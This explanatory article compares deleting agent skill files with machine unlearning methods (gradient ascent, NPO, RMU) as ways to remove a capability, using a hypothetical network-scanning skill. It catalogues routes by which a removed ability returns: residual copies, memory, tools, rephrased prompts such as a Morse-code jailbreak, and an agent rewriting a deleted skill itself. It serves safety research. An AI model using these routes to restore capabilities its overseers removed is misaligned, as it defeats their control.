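# Deleting skill files and machine unlearning as ways to remove an AI agent's capabilities

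## Skill files, weights and what counts as a capability

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to work through a task step by step. Its know-how is stored mainly in the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers set during training, and in files that the agent reads while it works. Since late 2025, a common format for these files has been the skill file, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads when a task calls for it. Someone who wants to remove an ability from an agent can delete files, or can change the weights so that the model loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest, which researchers call machine unlearning. The two methods differ greatly in their precision, the resources they require and how easily the ability returns, and using either one is not enough to show that the ability is gone.

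A language model alone only turns text into more text. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) describes an agent as a loop: the model receives an observation, reasons about it, and chooses an action, which produces the next observation. If the model writes a command, separate software called the harness has to run it and return the output. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai et al., 2026), the harness also determines which files and tools the model can reach, what carries over between sessions, how many steps a task may take, and which actions need a person's approval. The same weights in a different harness make a different agent, so a claim about what an agent can do is incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

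The weights are hard to work on directly because training spreads facts and procedural habits across all of them. Zhou, Chai and colleagues write that to update one fact, such as a country's head of state, a developer must retrain the model, use a special editing technique or patch it with further training, and each of these can disturb something else the model has learned.

Organisations write procedures down for their agents, much as they do for new staff, because people can read, edit and withdraw files. This also suggests deletion as a safety measure, since an ability that came from a folder ought to go away when the folder is deleted.

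### The skill-file format

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard, Agent Skills, that December. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), more than 70 agent platforms, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, had adopted it by 22 October 2026. People had published a million skills and installed them nearly 280 million times.

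Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a skill to be a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The file begins with a header that gives the skill's name (at most 64 characters) and a description (at most 1,024 characters) of what the skill does and when to use it. Instructions follow, in any format. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents, and other material such as templates. An agent's skill library is all the skill files available to it.

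A hypothetical company has an office agent that any employee can use. The IT department wrote it a skill file, "network-check", for scanning the company's network for weaknesses, such as machines running old software or services that outsiders can reach. The company now wants to remove this ability from the agent, because an intruder would find the same scan useful and most staff have no reason to run one. The model's training data also included security manuals and forum posts on the subject.

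The agent loads its skill files in three steps, a design that Agent Skills calls progressive disclosure. At startup, the harness gives the model only the name and description of each skill, which take up about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The office agent therefore begins every session with only a line or two about network-check. When an employee asks which machines in the branch office need attention, the request matches the description, so the agent reads all of SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping these instructions under 5,000 tokens. The agent then follows them, opening reference documents and running scripts as needed.

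An agent can run a script in a skill folder without reading it. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* uses the example of a PDF skill that includes a small program for extracting form fields. Claude runs the program without loading either the code or the PDF into its context, the text available to the model. A skill folder can therefore hold working programs as well as advice. An agent that loses the folder loses those programs and must write or find replacements, even if the model knows what they did.

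### Ability, file, willingness and permission

A skill file may supply only part of an ability, and how much it adds varies widely from task to task. In the PDF example, Claude knew a lot about PDFs before anyone wrote the skill, and the file added the means to manipulate them, for instance by filling in a form. Jones makes a similar point in *Agent Skills*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the standard. He says that an agent may know how to do a task but not know a team's own process or what the team considers a good result. In the office case, network-check may have supplied little beyond the company's address ranges and its report template, with the rest coming from the weights.

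A capability should be defined by results, as what an agent can achieve on a class of tasks when a competent tester tries to get it to succeed, given stated access to tools, files and weights. This deliberate effort by the tester is called elicitation.

The effort matters because a failure that nobody worked to prevent is weak evidence that a capability is missing. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), in an appendix on what evaluations measure, cites a philosophical account with the same core idea, that a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) gives a statistical version, in which a model has a capability if its average performance across a range of questions and prompts is well above a baseline. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can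 bring out, from absent ones, which a model would need training to acquire.

An average success rate is the wrong statistic for judging whether a capability has been removed, though it is reasonable for judging whether a product works. Suppose the office agent fails to scan the network under 99 phrasings of the request and succeeds every time under the hundredth. Its success rate averaged over phrasings is 1%, but it is 100% for anyone who knows the right phrasing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a similar real case, in which a system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. This was discovered only after the system's release.

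Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, build the worst case into their definition. They were concerned with private facts, and they measure how far an agent A can still recover them as

Rec(A) = sup over c and α of E[S(x; c, α)]

Here x is a question about the target, c is the condition under which the agent answers (from the model alone, with its memory, or with tools), and α is a strategy of prompting or tool use. S measures how much of the target appears anywhere in the run, including in the tool calls. For network scanning, S would record whether the scan worked. E averages over questions, and "sup" takes the highest value over all permitted combinations of condition and strategy. Removal succeeds if Rec falls below a chosen threshold and the agent's usefulness on everything else drops by no more than a second threshold. Since no tester can try every strategy, the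 true value of Rec may be higher than the measured one.

The clause about stated access matters just as much. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the word "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world, and points out that a system with no access to email cannot exercise its ability to use email. Similarly, an office agent with no means of sending network traffic cannot scan anything, whatever its weights contain, but it may be able to if it is given a command line.

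Willingness is separate from capability, so an agent that declines to scan the network may still be able to do it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls a tendency to act in some way a propensity, and criticises evaluations that confuse propensity with capability or with the rules that make a model refuse. More of a capability helps with a task, whereas too much of a propensity can do as much harm as too little. If a removal method only trains the model to refuse, the capability remains, and any tester who can persuade the model to comply can still elicit it. Lin and colleagues add that blanket refusal can make an agent appear to have forgotten private facts, but that it also impairs legitimate work on the same subject.

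Permissions belong to the harness. The skill-file format keeps them separate from the instructions, in an optional header field that lists tools the skill may use without further approval. The field is experimental, and not every agent supports it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that a skill may activate only if the current context permits every tool it declares. If the company withdraws access to the command line, network-check cannot run, even though its folder is unchanged.

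Taking away the command line removes the capability within the access that remains, but an administrator can fully restore the old agent with a small change of settings. It seems cleaner to count permissions as part of the stated access, so that anyone who claims removal has to specify whether the claim still holds once someone changes them.

### Where one capability can lie

Lin and colleagues distinguish three channels through which an agent can get information: its weights, its persistent memory and its tools. Skill files are a fourth. The office agent may well have information about network scanning in all four. Its weights hold what the model learned from manuals, and its skill folder holds the IT department's procedure. Its memory may contain notes on last month's scan, including the commands it ran, and a web search would find the scanning program's documentation in seconds.

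In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) reviewed 124 papers and found the word "skill" used for six different kinds of thing. These include folders with a SKILL.md file, records of past runs, and adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that developers attach to a model. Nobody can read an adapter as text or revise it without more training, so an order to "delete the skill" may refer to something with no skill file to delete.

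Memory is the easiest place to overlook. An agent may store a conversation, then a summary of it, then an index entry for the summary, after which deleting the original does little to remove the information. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) tested whether six memory systems, and a model that kept the full conversation in its context, could forget particular information on request. They retained information reliably but largely failed to forget it, and almost no request passed all of the checks. The test covered only synthetic conversations, and an agent with tools can also leave material in caches, logs and outside services. Zhou, Chai and colleagues expect a similar problem with skill files, in which an agent keeps following an old procedure after its file has changed because the session or a cached summary still contains it, though they acknowledge that direct evidence is limited.

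In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models after unlearning, first alone and then as agents with tools such as web search. The scores measure how much of the supposedly forgotten material the models can still produce. On knowledge from copyrighted books, unlearning lowered the score from 37.9 to 9.7, and tools raised it to 29.8. On facts about public figures, unlearning lowered the score from 57.7 to 44.6, and tools raised it to 68.6, above the original model's score without tools.

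These experiments concern facts, which are among the easiest things to look up. To scan a network from documentation, an agent must follow a procedure and have a program to run, so the figures do not carry over directly. But in both cases, removing something from one place leaves the others unchanged. Content can also be copied between these places. Li describes systems that turn records of past runs into new skill files, and others that train the content of skill files into weights. If the company's agent does either, the contents of network-check may already have spread beyond the folder.

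### Who might bring it back

The agent itself might restore a deleted skill, without any ill intent. Many agents now maintain their own libraries, adding skills that worked and pruning stale ones, and Anthropic wrote in its original post that it hoped agents would come to create, edit and evaluate skills on their own. If an office agent has lost network-check and gets a request that needs it, the agent might work out the procedure again and save it as a new skill file, which would be good library maintenance.

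A user who can write prompts or add files has more options, such as pasting the instructions into a request, installing someone else's scanning skill from a public collection, or searching for phrasing that still works. Chen and colleagues assume roughly this kind of opponent, though a stronger one than an ordinary employee. Their opponent is a business that builds its own agent on a released model and controls both the prompts and the tools. The model's developer can change the weights before release but has no control afterwards.

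Whoever holds the weights can do all of this and can also train the model further. If the company rents the office agent's model over the internet, only the provider holds the weights, so the company cannot carry out unlearning on them itself. If the agent runs on a model with downloadable weights, anyone with a copy can retrain it, and deleting network-check from the company's server does not affect those copies.

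## What deleting a skill file takes away

Suppose a company administrator runs a command to uninstall network-check, which removes the skill's folder from the office agent's project. The agent may then be unable to scan the network, or it may scan as well as before, depending on which other copies of the skill it can still load and how well the model scans without instructions.

### Which copies an uninstall command removes

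An uninstall command deletes a skill from particular folders. *chainctl skills uninstall*, a manual page from the software-security company Chainguard, describes a command that by default removes the current project's copy of a skill. If the machine also has a global copy, which every project can use, the command leaves it in place and prints a warning. The user must run the command again with an extra option to remove that copy. Neither run changes the registry from which people install the skill, so anyone with permission to install skills can fetch it again.

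Some other installers keep one master folder for each skill and link to it from the folders of the agents that use it. If the administrator removes network-check from the office agent alone, the master folder stays as long as another agent on the machine uses it. Skills can also be stored outside folders. *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distributes 216,938 skills, including 1,182 on security, as database files that an agent can search offline.

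Deleting one copy of a skill can even make the agent start using another. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, an organisation-wide skill overrides a personal skill of the same name, and a personal skill overrides a project's. If an employee has both personal and project copies of network-check, the agent ignores the project copy, so deleting it changes nothing. Deleting the personal copy makes the agent switch to the project copy, which may be an older version. Claude Code's cloud sessions load skills from the employee's online account and the project's shared repository, not from the personal folder on the employee's computer, so a scheduled cloud job could keep using network-check after the employee had deleted it from the laptop.

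If the administrator finds and deletes every copy, the harness drops the skill's name and description from the list it gives the model. Claude Code does this even in a running session. Without that entry, the model has no sign that the company ever had a scanning procedure. It cannot open the instructions or reference documents, or run the scripts. Deletion also removes any advance approval for tools that the skill's header granted, but not the tools themselves. The office agent could still ask to run a scanning program, though it might now need a person's approval.

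Deleting a skill file has less effect on a session that has already opened it. Claude Code puts the file's instructions into the conversation as a message, and they stay there until the session ends. When Claude Code condenses a long conversation, it re-attaches up to the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill. Such a message is one kind of residual copy, meaning material outside the weights that someone can use to rebuild a deleted skill file.

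### What the weights still supply

None of these steps changes the weights. An agent that has lost every copy of a skill file is the same system that testers run without the file to measure how much it helps. Deletion moves the agent from its aided pass rate, the share of tasks it completes with the file, to its unaided pass rate, the share it completes without the file. The unaided rate is only a lower bound on the agent's remaining capability, because testers don't attempt elicitation in an ordinary run.

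*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents passed 87 tasks from eight fields with and without skill files. Each task comes with its own data, one or more skill files written by people who know the work, and a script that checks the result. Most would take a human specialist between one and four hours. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, three times with the skill files and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. The task instructions never mentioned the files, so the agent had to notice them and decide to open them. The average pass rate was 50.5% with the files and 33.9% without.

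Agents passed 50.5% of tasks with skill files and 33.9% without them. Someone deciding whether to install a skill would look at the difference, 16.6 points. For removal, the ratio is more useful, because it shows that an agent that lost its files would still pass about 67% as many tasks. The ratio varies a good deal by field. The table gives the pass rates that Li and colleagues report and the ratios calculated from them.

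| Field | Tasks | Without skill files | With skill files | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media and content production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 49% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 57% |
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 59% |
| Industrial and physical systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 60% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 61% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 76% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 76% |
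| Mathematics and operations research | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 82% |

Li and colleagues suggest that skill files help most in fields that depend on specialised procedures that are rare in training data, and least where training already covers the work well. This is consistent with mathematics and software engineering being at the bottom of the table. The cybersecurity row is the closest to network-check, but it covers only seven tasks, and the researchers advise against drawing general conclusions from so few.

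The gain also depends on the model and the harness it runs in. It ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 for GLM 5.1, both in the OpenHands harness. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Across the 18 configurations, the share of the aided pass rate that remained without the files ranged from 52% to 85%. A high share can be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite kept 80% of its aided pass rate, but that rate was only 20.1%, so it had little to lose, and it had opened the files in fewer than half of its runs. A small gain from a file therefore does not by itself show that the model already has the ability.

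The averages also obscure tasks on which deleting the skill file would remove nearly all of an agent's ability. Without the file, the pass rate fell from 81.5% to zero on detecting intrusions in network traffic, and from 68.5% to zero on analysing hedge funds' filings with the US financial regulator. On a third task, agents had to identify stations at risk of flooding from river records. Without the file, they tried simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. The pass rate rose to 68.5% with the file, which named the US Geological Survey's standard method, the Log-Pearson Type III distribution, and gave the function calls to apply it. Because this method is published, the models may well have learned it in training but failed to apply it. A user who included its name in the request might therefore restore much of the ability that deletion removed.

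On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the skill files. Some files prescribed a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. Others led the agent to abandon a better approach of its own or to use software it could not debug. If network-check were such a file, deleting it would make the office agent slightly better at scanning.

### When tools make the instructions redundant

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) found that written guidance had a much smaller effect on an agent's ability to break into computer systems. The study used 15 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the competitor breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or website to recover a hidden string, the flag. The agent was built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the documents in its context varied. They ranged over four levels, from 591 tokens describing its tools to 36,001 tokens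 that included lessons from earlier sessions and templates for different kinds of attack. The agent attempted each challenge three times at each level, for a total of 180 runs of up to an hour each.

The agent succeeded in 35 of 45 runs (77.8%) without the procedural documents and 39 of 45 (86.7%) with all of them. The first rate is about 90% of the second, and the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.71).

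*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a second paper on the same runs, treats the documents as equivalent to skill files and offers an explanation. The agent's tools returned precise, structured results within seconds. A port scanner listed open ports, a debugger showed the state of memory, and an attack either produced the flag or did not. Chacko and colleagues argue that an agent with such feedback can correct its procedure as it goes, so it needs a written one less. They predict that files would help more if the same tools returned unstructured text, but have not yet tested this.

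Hugglestone and colleagues also acknowledge a simpler explanation, which is that the agent already passed 77.8% of the time without documents and had little room for improvement. It solved nine of the 15 challenges on every attempt at every level of documentation. On the other six, it succeeded in 44.4% of runs without the documents and 66.7% with all of them. The first rate is 67% of the second, the same as the SkillsBench average, but with 18 runs at each level, this gap is not significant either. The 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from −6.8 to 24.6 points, which includes both zero and the 18.9 points that skill files added on the cybersecurity tasks in SkillsBench. The two results are therefore compatible, and the study by Hugglestone and colleagues is too small to show that the documents were useless.

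The experiment also used a single model, which is no longer available. The researchers loaded all the documents at the start of a run, whereas an agent opens skill files on demand. The tools were the same at every level, so the experiment removed only written advice, not programs. Deleting a skill folder that contains scripts removes the programs too.

Individual challenges are more informative than the totals. In one, the agent had to recover a PIN by measuring how long a program took to reject wrong guesses. Without guidance on timing attacks, it fell back on symbolic execution, which works out inputs from a program's logic and doesn't help here, and it failed every time. The agent recovered the PIN only at the two levels with attack templates, in two of three runs at one level and one of three at the other. It could not tell from the tools' feedback that it had picked the wrong kind of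 attack. In another challenge, a single tool call did nearly the whole job, and the agent finished within three minutes at every level.

Scanning a network looks more like the second case. A scanner immediately shows which machines answered and which ports are open, so an agent that gets a command wrong can notice the mistake and try again. If the office agent keeps its command line and a scanning program, deleting the IT department's instructions may only slightly reduce its ability to scan.

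### What the model would not write itself

Another way to find out what an expert's skill file contributes is to replace it with one the model writes. Li and colleagues tried this with three configurations. They removed the expert files, had the agent write skill files for the task without solving it, and then gave only those files to a fresh agent. The fresh agents scored 8.1, 11.3 and 11.5 points lower than agents with no skill files.

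An agent may still be able to rewrite a deleted skill. In a sample of the runs, the researchers found that many agents had never opened the new files. In one harness, agents wrote the files and solved the task in a single run, and the writing sometimes used up the effort that the task needed. Some files that agents did use contained confidently stated errors, such as a script for reading vital signs from radar data whose plausibility limits were too loose to flag its own bad output. The low scores therefore reflect these other problems as well as poor content. The agents were also writing about a task they had not attempted, and an agent that saves a procedure after it has worked is in a better position to write a useful skill.

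*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) separates the content of skill files from these complications. In its main experiment, six models rewrote expert skill files 30 times, with no task to test the result on. The average pass rate on SkillsBench fell from 40.2% with the original files to 25.7% with the final rewrites.

To see what the files had lost, Guo and colleagues split each expert-written original into items, such as a list entry, a paragraph or a block of code. They also had each model write ten skill files of its own from a one-sentence description of the topic. Another model judged which of the original's items appeared, in substance, in the ten files. The researchers counted items that appeared in none of them as things the model would not write by itself. Across all their benchmarks, 23.1% of these items survived the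 rewriting, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten.

In a follow-up test that comes closer to deletion, the researchers cut slightly under a quarter of the text from each original SkillsBench file, in two versions. One version lost only items that the model would not write itself. The other lost the same number of words, taken only from items that the model did write at least once. Two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, then ran each version once on all 87 tasks. Without the unfamiliar items, Luna's pass rate was 5.7 points lower than with the full file, and Sol's was 3.4 points lower. Without the familiar items, Luna's was 2.3 points higher and Sol's was 1.1 points lower. Cutting the unfamiliar text therefore left Luna's pass rate 8.0 points lower than cutting the familiar text did, and Sol's 2.3 points lower.

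These numbers are small for a single run. One task out of 87 is worth 1.15 points, so the second model's gap is two tasks. When GPT-5.6-Luna repeated the whole benchmark with an unchanged skill file, its score had a standard deviation of 3.9 points. The reverse experiment gives stronger evidence because the researchers repeated it. They took the worn-down files and restored either the unfamiliar lost items, which the model would not write, or the other lost items. Averaged over repeated runs, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 10.4 points for GPT-5.6-Luna and 7.9 for GPT-6.1-Sol, while restoring the others recovered 3.2 and 2.9.

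A model may know things it doesn't write down. For example, a model that describes network scanning in general terms may still produce a particular command when a task requires it. But the agents in these experiments did worse without the unfamiliar items, even though they had their tools and task environment throughout. On average, then, they did not make up the loss from their own knowledge or from what they could find while working.

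### When deletion removes much

Deleting a skill file removes much of a capability when the file holds knowledge that the model lacks and cannot get from its environment. Without the file, a model may still work out a procedure from a tool's error messages, or may not need that feedback if training covered the procedure thoroughly.

Most of network-check probably fails this test, since the model's training covered the general method and the scanner's output exposes mistakes. An agent on the network can often find the address ranges too. Deletion would take away information such as the list of fragile machines that nobody should scan during working hours, or the IT department's rules for which findings are urgent. Losing this information makes the agent worse at its legitimate job but would hardly hinder an intruder.

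Deletion would take away more if the folder described an unpublished flaw in the company's door-access system and included a working program to exploit it. No training data would cover the flaw, and ordinary use of the doors would not reveal it. Without the folder, an agent would have to rediscover the flaw and write the program, which is far harder than following instructions.

### Usefulness tests as evidence about removal

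The figures above come from experiments on whether skill files are worth having. They are only rough estimates of the effect of deleting one, and can be too high or too low.

Deleting an ordinary file from an ordinary library would tend to remove less than the SkillsBench average, and one reason is the benchmark's choice of tasks and files. SkillsBench excluded tasks on which skill files made no measurable difference, and took its files from the top quarter by quality. Its files average 10.1 on a 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public skill files in general. The agent also had only files meant for its task, so it did not have to search a large library. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that such hand-picked files give an upper bound on what skills contribute, since an agent at work has to recognise the right file among many irrelevant ones.

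The researchers in these experiments also didn't try hard to make the unaided agent succeed, and repeated attempts alone can make a difference. Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Luna 16 times on each task with the original files and 16 times with files degraded by rewriting. The average pass rate for one attempt was 39.9% with the original files and 26.7% with the degraded ones, a ratio of 67%. The agent solved 75.3% of tasks at least once in 16 attempts with the original files and 63.2% with the degraded ones, a ratio of 84%. The files were degraded rather than deleted, but the results show how much an apparent loss can shrink when the agent gets more attempts. Some of the loss remained, since the agent solved 14 tasks at least once with the original files but never with the degraded ones.

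Pass-or-fail scoring can also exaggerate how much capability is lost when a skill file is deleted. In one failed SkillsBench run, the agent had to find an earthquake and calculate its distance from the nearest plate boundary. It identified the right earthquake and used the right formula, but took the wrong point on the boundary, so it passed seven of the eight checks and failed the task. Many skill files help by supplying such details, including the exact file format that the checker expects. A nearly correct answer may be worthless in a product, but an agent that gets seven of eight steps right on a dangerous task has kept most of the capability that worried people, and a person could finish the job.

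SkillsBench deletes the working environment after every run, so the unaided agent never has notes from an earlier success, whereas the office agent may have a record of last month's scan. Dong and colleagues call memory an uncontrolled second source of procedural knowledge. Their benchmark will run every agent with no skill file, with a hand-picked one and with a whole library to choose from, each with memory off and on. Of these six conditions, the one with memory but no skill file is closest to the situation of an office agent that has just lost network-check. The benchmark covers 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any in SkillsBench. The design was published in November 2026, before the runs were complete.

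## What unlearning changes in the weights

After the company deletes every copy of network-check, the office agent still has whatever its model learned about scanning from security manuals and forum posts. Removing that too means changing the weights. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace the word "unlearning" to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang. Most early work served privacy law, which lets people ask a company to delete their data even after it has trained a model on that data. The standard definitions still reflect this origin, since they concern the influence of particular training examples and do not mention abilities.

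### Exact and approximate unlearning

Suppose a developer trains a model on a dataset D and later wants to remove the effect of the forget set F, the examples that represent what the model should lose. The straightforward way is to retrain from scratch on D without F. An unlearning method starts from the trained model and tries to reach the same result with much less computation.

Training is partly random, so "the same result" needs a definition. Two runs on the same data begin from different random weights and go through the examples in a different order, and they end with different weights. The definition therefore compares all the weights that each procedure might produce, and how likely each outcome is. With A for the training procedure and U for the unlearning method, unlearning is exact if

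U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F)

If this holds, nobody can tell from the weights whether the developer unlearned F or never trained on it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that matching answers on a finite set of prompts would not be enough. According to *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), a report on a competition between unlearning methods, the only known way to achieve exact unlearning in a neural network is to retrain all or part of it.

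Approximate unlearning allows a small difference between the two distributions. For every set R of possible weights, it requires

P(retrained weights fall in R) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned weights fall in R) + δ

and the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.105. When retraining lands in R 20% of the time, unlearning must land there between 18.1% and 22.1% of the time. Setting both ε and δ to zero gives exact unlearning. Researchers have proved guarantees of this kind for simple models and for some special training procedures, but *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that most current work only tests for approximate unlearning by experiment.

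### Why large models rarely have a retrained reference

Such an experiment needs retrained models, usually several, for comparison. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones, which was feasible because the models were small image classifiers. For a large language model, even one retraining is usually too expensive.

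The request may not identify a forget set either. The office agent's knowledge of scanning came from an unknown number of documents, and a company that downloads a model generally cannot see its training data. The company can collect texts about scanning to use as the forget set, but the model may never have trained on those texts, and it certainly trained on others.

A third difficulty is that the retrained model might still be able to scan. If the developer retrains without one security manual out of hundreds, the new model learns the same material from the rest. Leaving the original model almost unchanged is then correct under the standard definition. Triantafillou and colleagues propose calling the removal of the effect of examples listed for removal "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, which they define by comparison with a model retrained without any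 example of that behaviour, listed or not.

This second definition is closer to what the company wants, but it assumes that someone can identify those examples. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general abilities from it, such as detecting edges in images, which a model may learn from almost any picture. Network scanning is more specific, but it draws on programming and knowledge of how networks work, and a model without either would be of little use to an IT department.

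Researchers get around these problems by building test cases in which they know what the model should be like after unlearning. The TOFU benchmark consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since no real text mentions them, a researcher can train one model on all 200 and another on, say, 180, and then test whether unlearning the other 20 makes the first model resemble the second.

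### The forget and retain objective

Without a reference to aim at directly, most methods define a quantity for further training to minimise. Xu and colleagues write it in the general form

J(w) = λ_f · L_forget(w) + λ_r · L_retain(w) + γ · Ω(w, w₀)

where w stands for the new weights and w₀ for the original ones. The forgetting loss, L_forget, is low when the model does badly on the forget set, in a sense that differs from method to method. The retaining loss, L_retain, is low when the model still does well on the retain set, the examples that stand for what it should keep. If the original training data are unavailable, the developer has to choose a substitute, such as general text. The last term, Ω, grows as the new weights move away from the old ones, which discourages changes that neither set would reveal. Some methods omit it. The multipliers λ_f, λ_r and γ set how much each term counts,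 and the developer chooses them.

To see how the terms interact, suppose that two numbers in the office agent's model matter. The number a stands for general knowledge of networks, and b stands for knowledge specific to scanning. The agent's score on fault-finding, which the company wants to keep, is a, and its score on scanning is a + b. At the start, a is 6 and b is 3, so the agent scores 6 on fault-finding and 9 on scanning.

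Let the forgetting loss be the scanning score itself, the retaining loss the squared change in the fault-finding score, and the last term the sum of the squared changes in a and b. With λ_f = 1 and γ = 0.125, a little calculus gives the values that minimise J:

a = 6 − 1 / (2(λ_r + 0.125)) and b = 3 − 1 / (2 × 0.125) = −1

| Weight on retaining (λ_r) | a | b | Fault-finding | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
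| Before unlearning | 6 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.125 | 4 | −1 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.375 | 5 | −1 | 5 | 4 |

With no retaining term, scanning drops to 1 but fault-finding drops to 2. Raising λ_r restores fault-finding, but each point restored also restores a point of scanning, because both tasks use a. Only lowering b reduces scanning without reducing fault-finding. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) contains a similar general result for real networks. Along any direction in the weights where the two terms conflict significantly, an update that improves one must worsen the other. A real model's weights also aren't labeled as a or b, so the training process has to find the changes that remove one skill without harming the other.

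Minimising J is also a different goal from matching a retrained model. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) points out that the usual objective becomes the retraining objective when the weight on forgetting is zero. Any reward for doing badly on the forget set therefore moves the target away from exact unlearning. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues show how far the target can move when the forget and retain sets are similar. In the simplest case covered by their formulas, all the examples are interchangeable, so retraining without a tenth of them would give the same model as before, and exact unlearning would change nothing. But the forgetting and retaining losses cancel out, and the remaining penalty, which in their version favours small weights, shrinks the model's only weight to zero.

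### Gradient ascent

The oldest way to define the forgetting loss is to reverse ordinary training. A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. Its loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the actual next token, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. Gradient ascent moves the weights in the opposite direction for a text in the forget set, so the model assigns that text a lower probability.

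This process has no end point, because log p can fall without limit. As p falls from 0.5 to 0.01 to 0.0001, log p falls from −0.7 to −4.6 to −9.2. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, in a simple classifier, the push stays about as strong after the model has stopped giving the unwanted answer. The weights keep moving at a steady rate, and everything else the model does suffers. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse, in which the model produces gibberish.

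Zhang and colleagues tested gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion weights. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, the model came closest to the retrained model at the sixth step and then rapidly got worse. A developer would need to know in advance to stop there, and they found no pattern in the best stopping time. In the image experiments by Mavrothalassitis and colleagues, most runs either hardly changed the model or broke it. Adding descent steps on the retain set did not reliably help.

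### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow this drift. It adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, a better and a worse one, and it keeps only the worse answers, which are the texts to forget. Its loss for one text is

L_forget = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the probability the model now gives the text, p₀ is the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. When p becomes very small, the loss approaches zero and has nowhere further to go.

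An NPO step on a text is a gradient-ascent step multiplied by the factor 2p^β / (p^β + p₀^β), where p is the probability the model now gives the text and p₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning. At the start p equals p₀ and the factor is 1. With β = 1, the factor falls to 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely, so examples the model has already forgotten almost stop contributing. Zhang and colleagues proved that, in a simple classifier, the weights drift in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, and in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent.

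On TOFU, forgetting counted as meaningful if a statistical test could not distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one on the forget set (p > 0.05). When the model had to forget 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors, NPO with a retaining loss was the only method that passed this test while keeping most of the model's general performance.

Raising the retaining loss's weight from 0 to 2 also improved forgetting, even though the two losses worked against each other in the small example. This is probably because TOFU measures closeness to a retrained model, which answers questions about an unknown author fluently but wrongly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retaining loss preserves the fluency while NPO removes the facts. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again.

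Lowering the probability of one text raises the probability of others, since the probabilities add up to one. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a "squeezing effect" in which some of the probability removed from the forgotten text moves to paraphrases of it. That may be acceptable for private data if the concern is a verbatim record, but a scanning procedure still works when it is paraphrased.

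### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both act on the model's output. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced, acts on its activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes from a text and passes to the next. The method keeps a frozen copy of the original model for comparison and picks one random direction u, which stays fixed throughout. At every training step, it takes a sample from each of two kinds of text and lowers a weighted sum of their losses. On text about the hazardous subject, it trains the model so that its activations at a chosen layer move towards c · u, where c is a large constant:

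L_forget = average over tokens of ‖activation − c · u‖²

The unlearning method changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. On ordinary text from Wikipedia, it keeps the activations close to those of a frozen copy of the original model. On hazardous text, the later layers receive a strong signal that is unrelated to the subject and mostly unusable.

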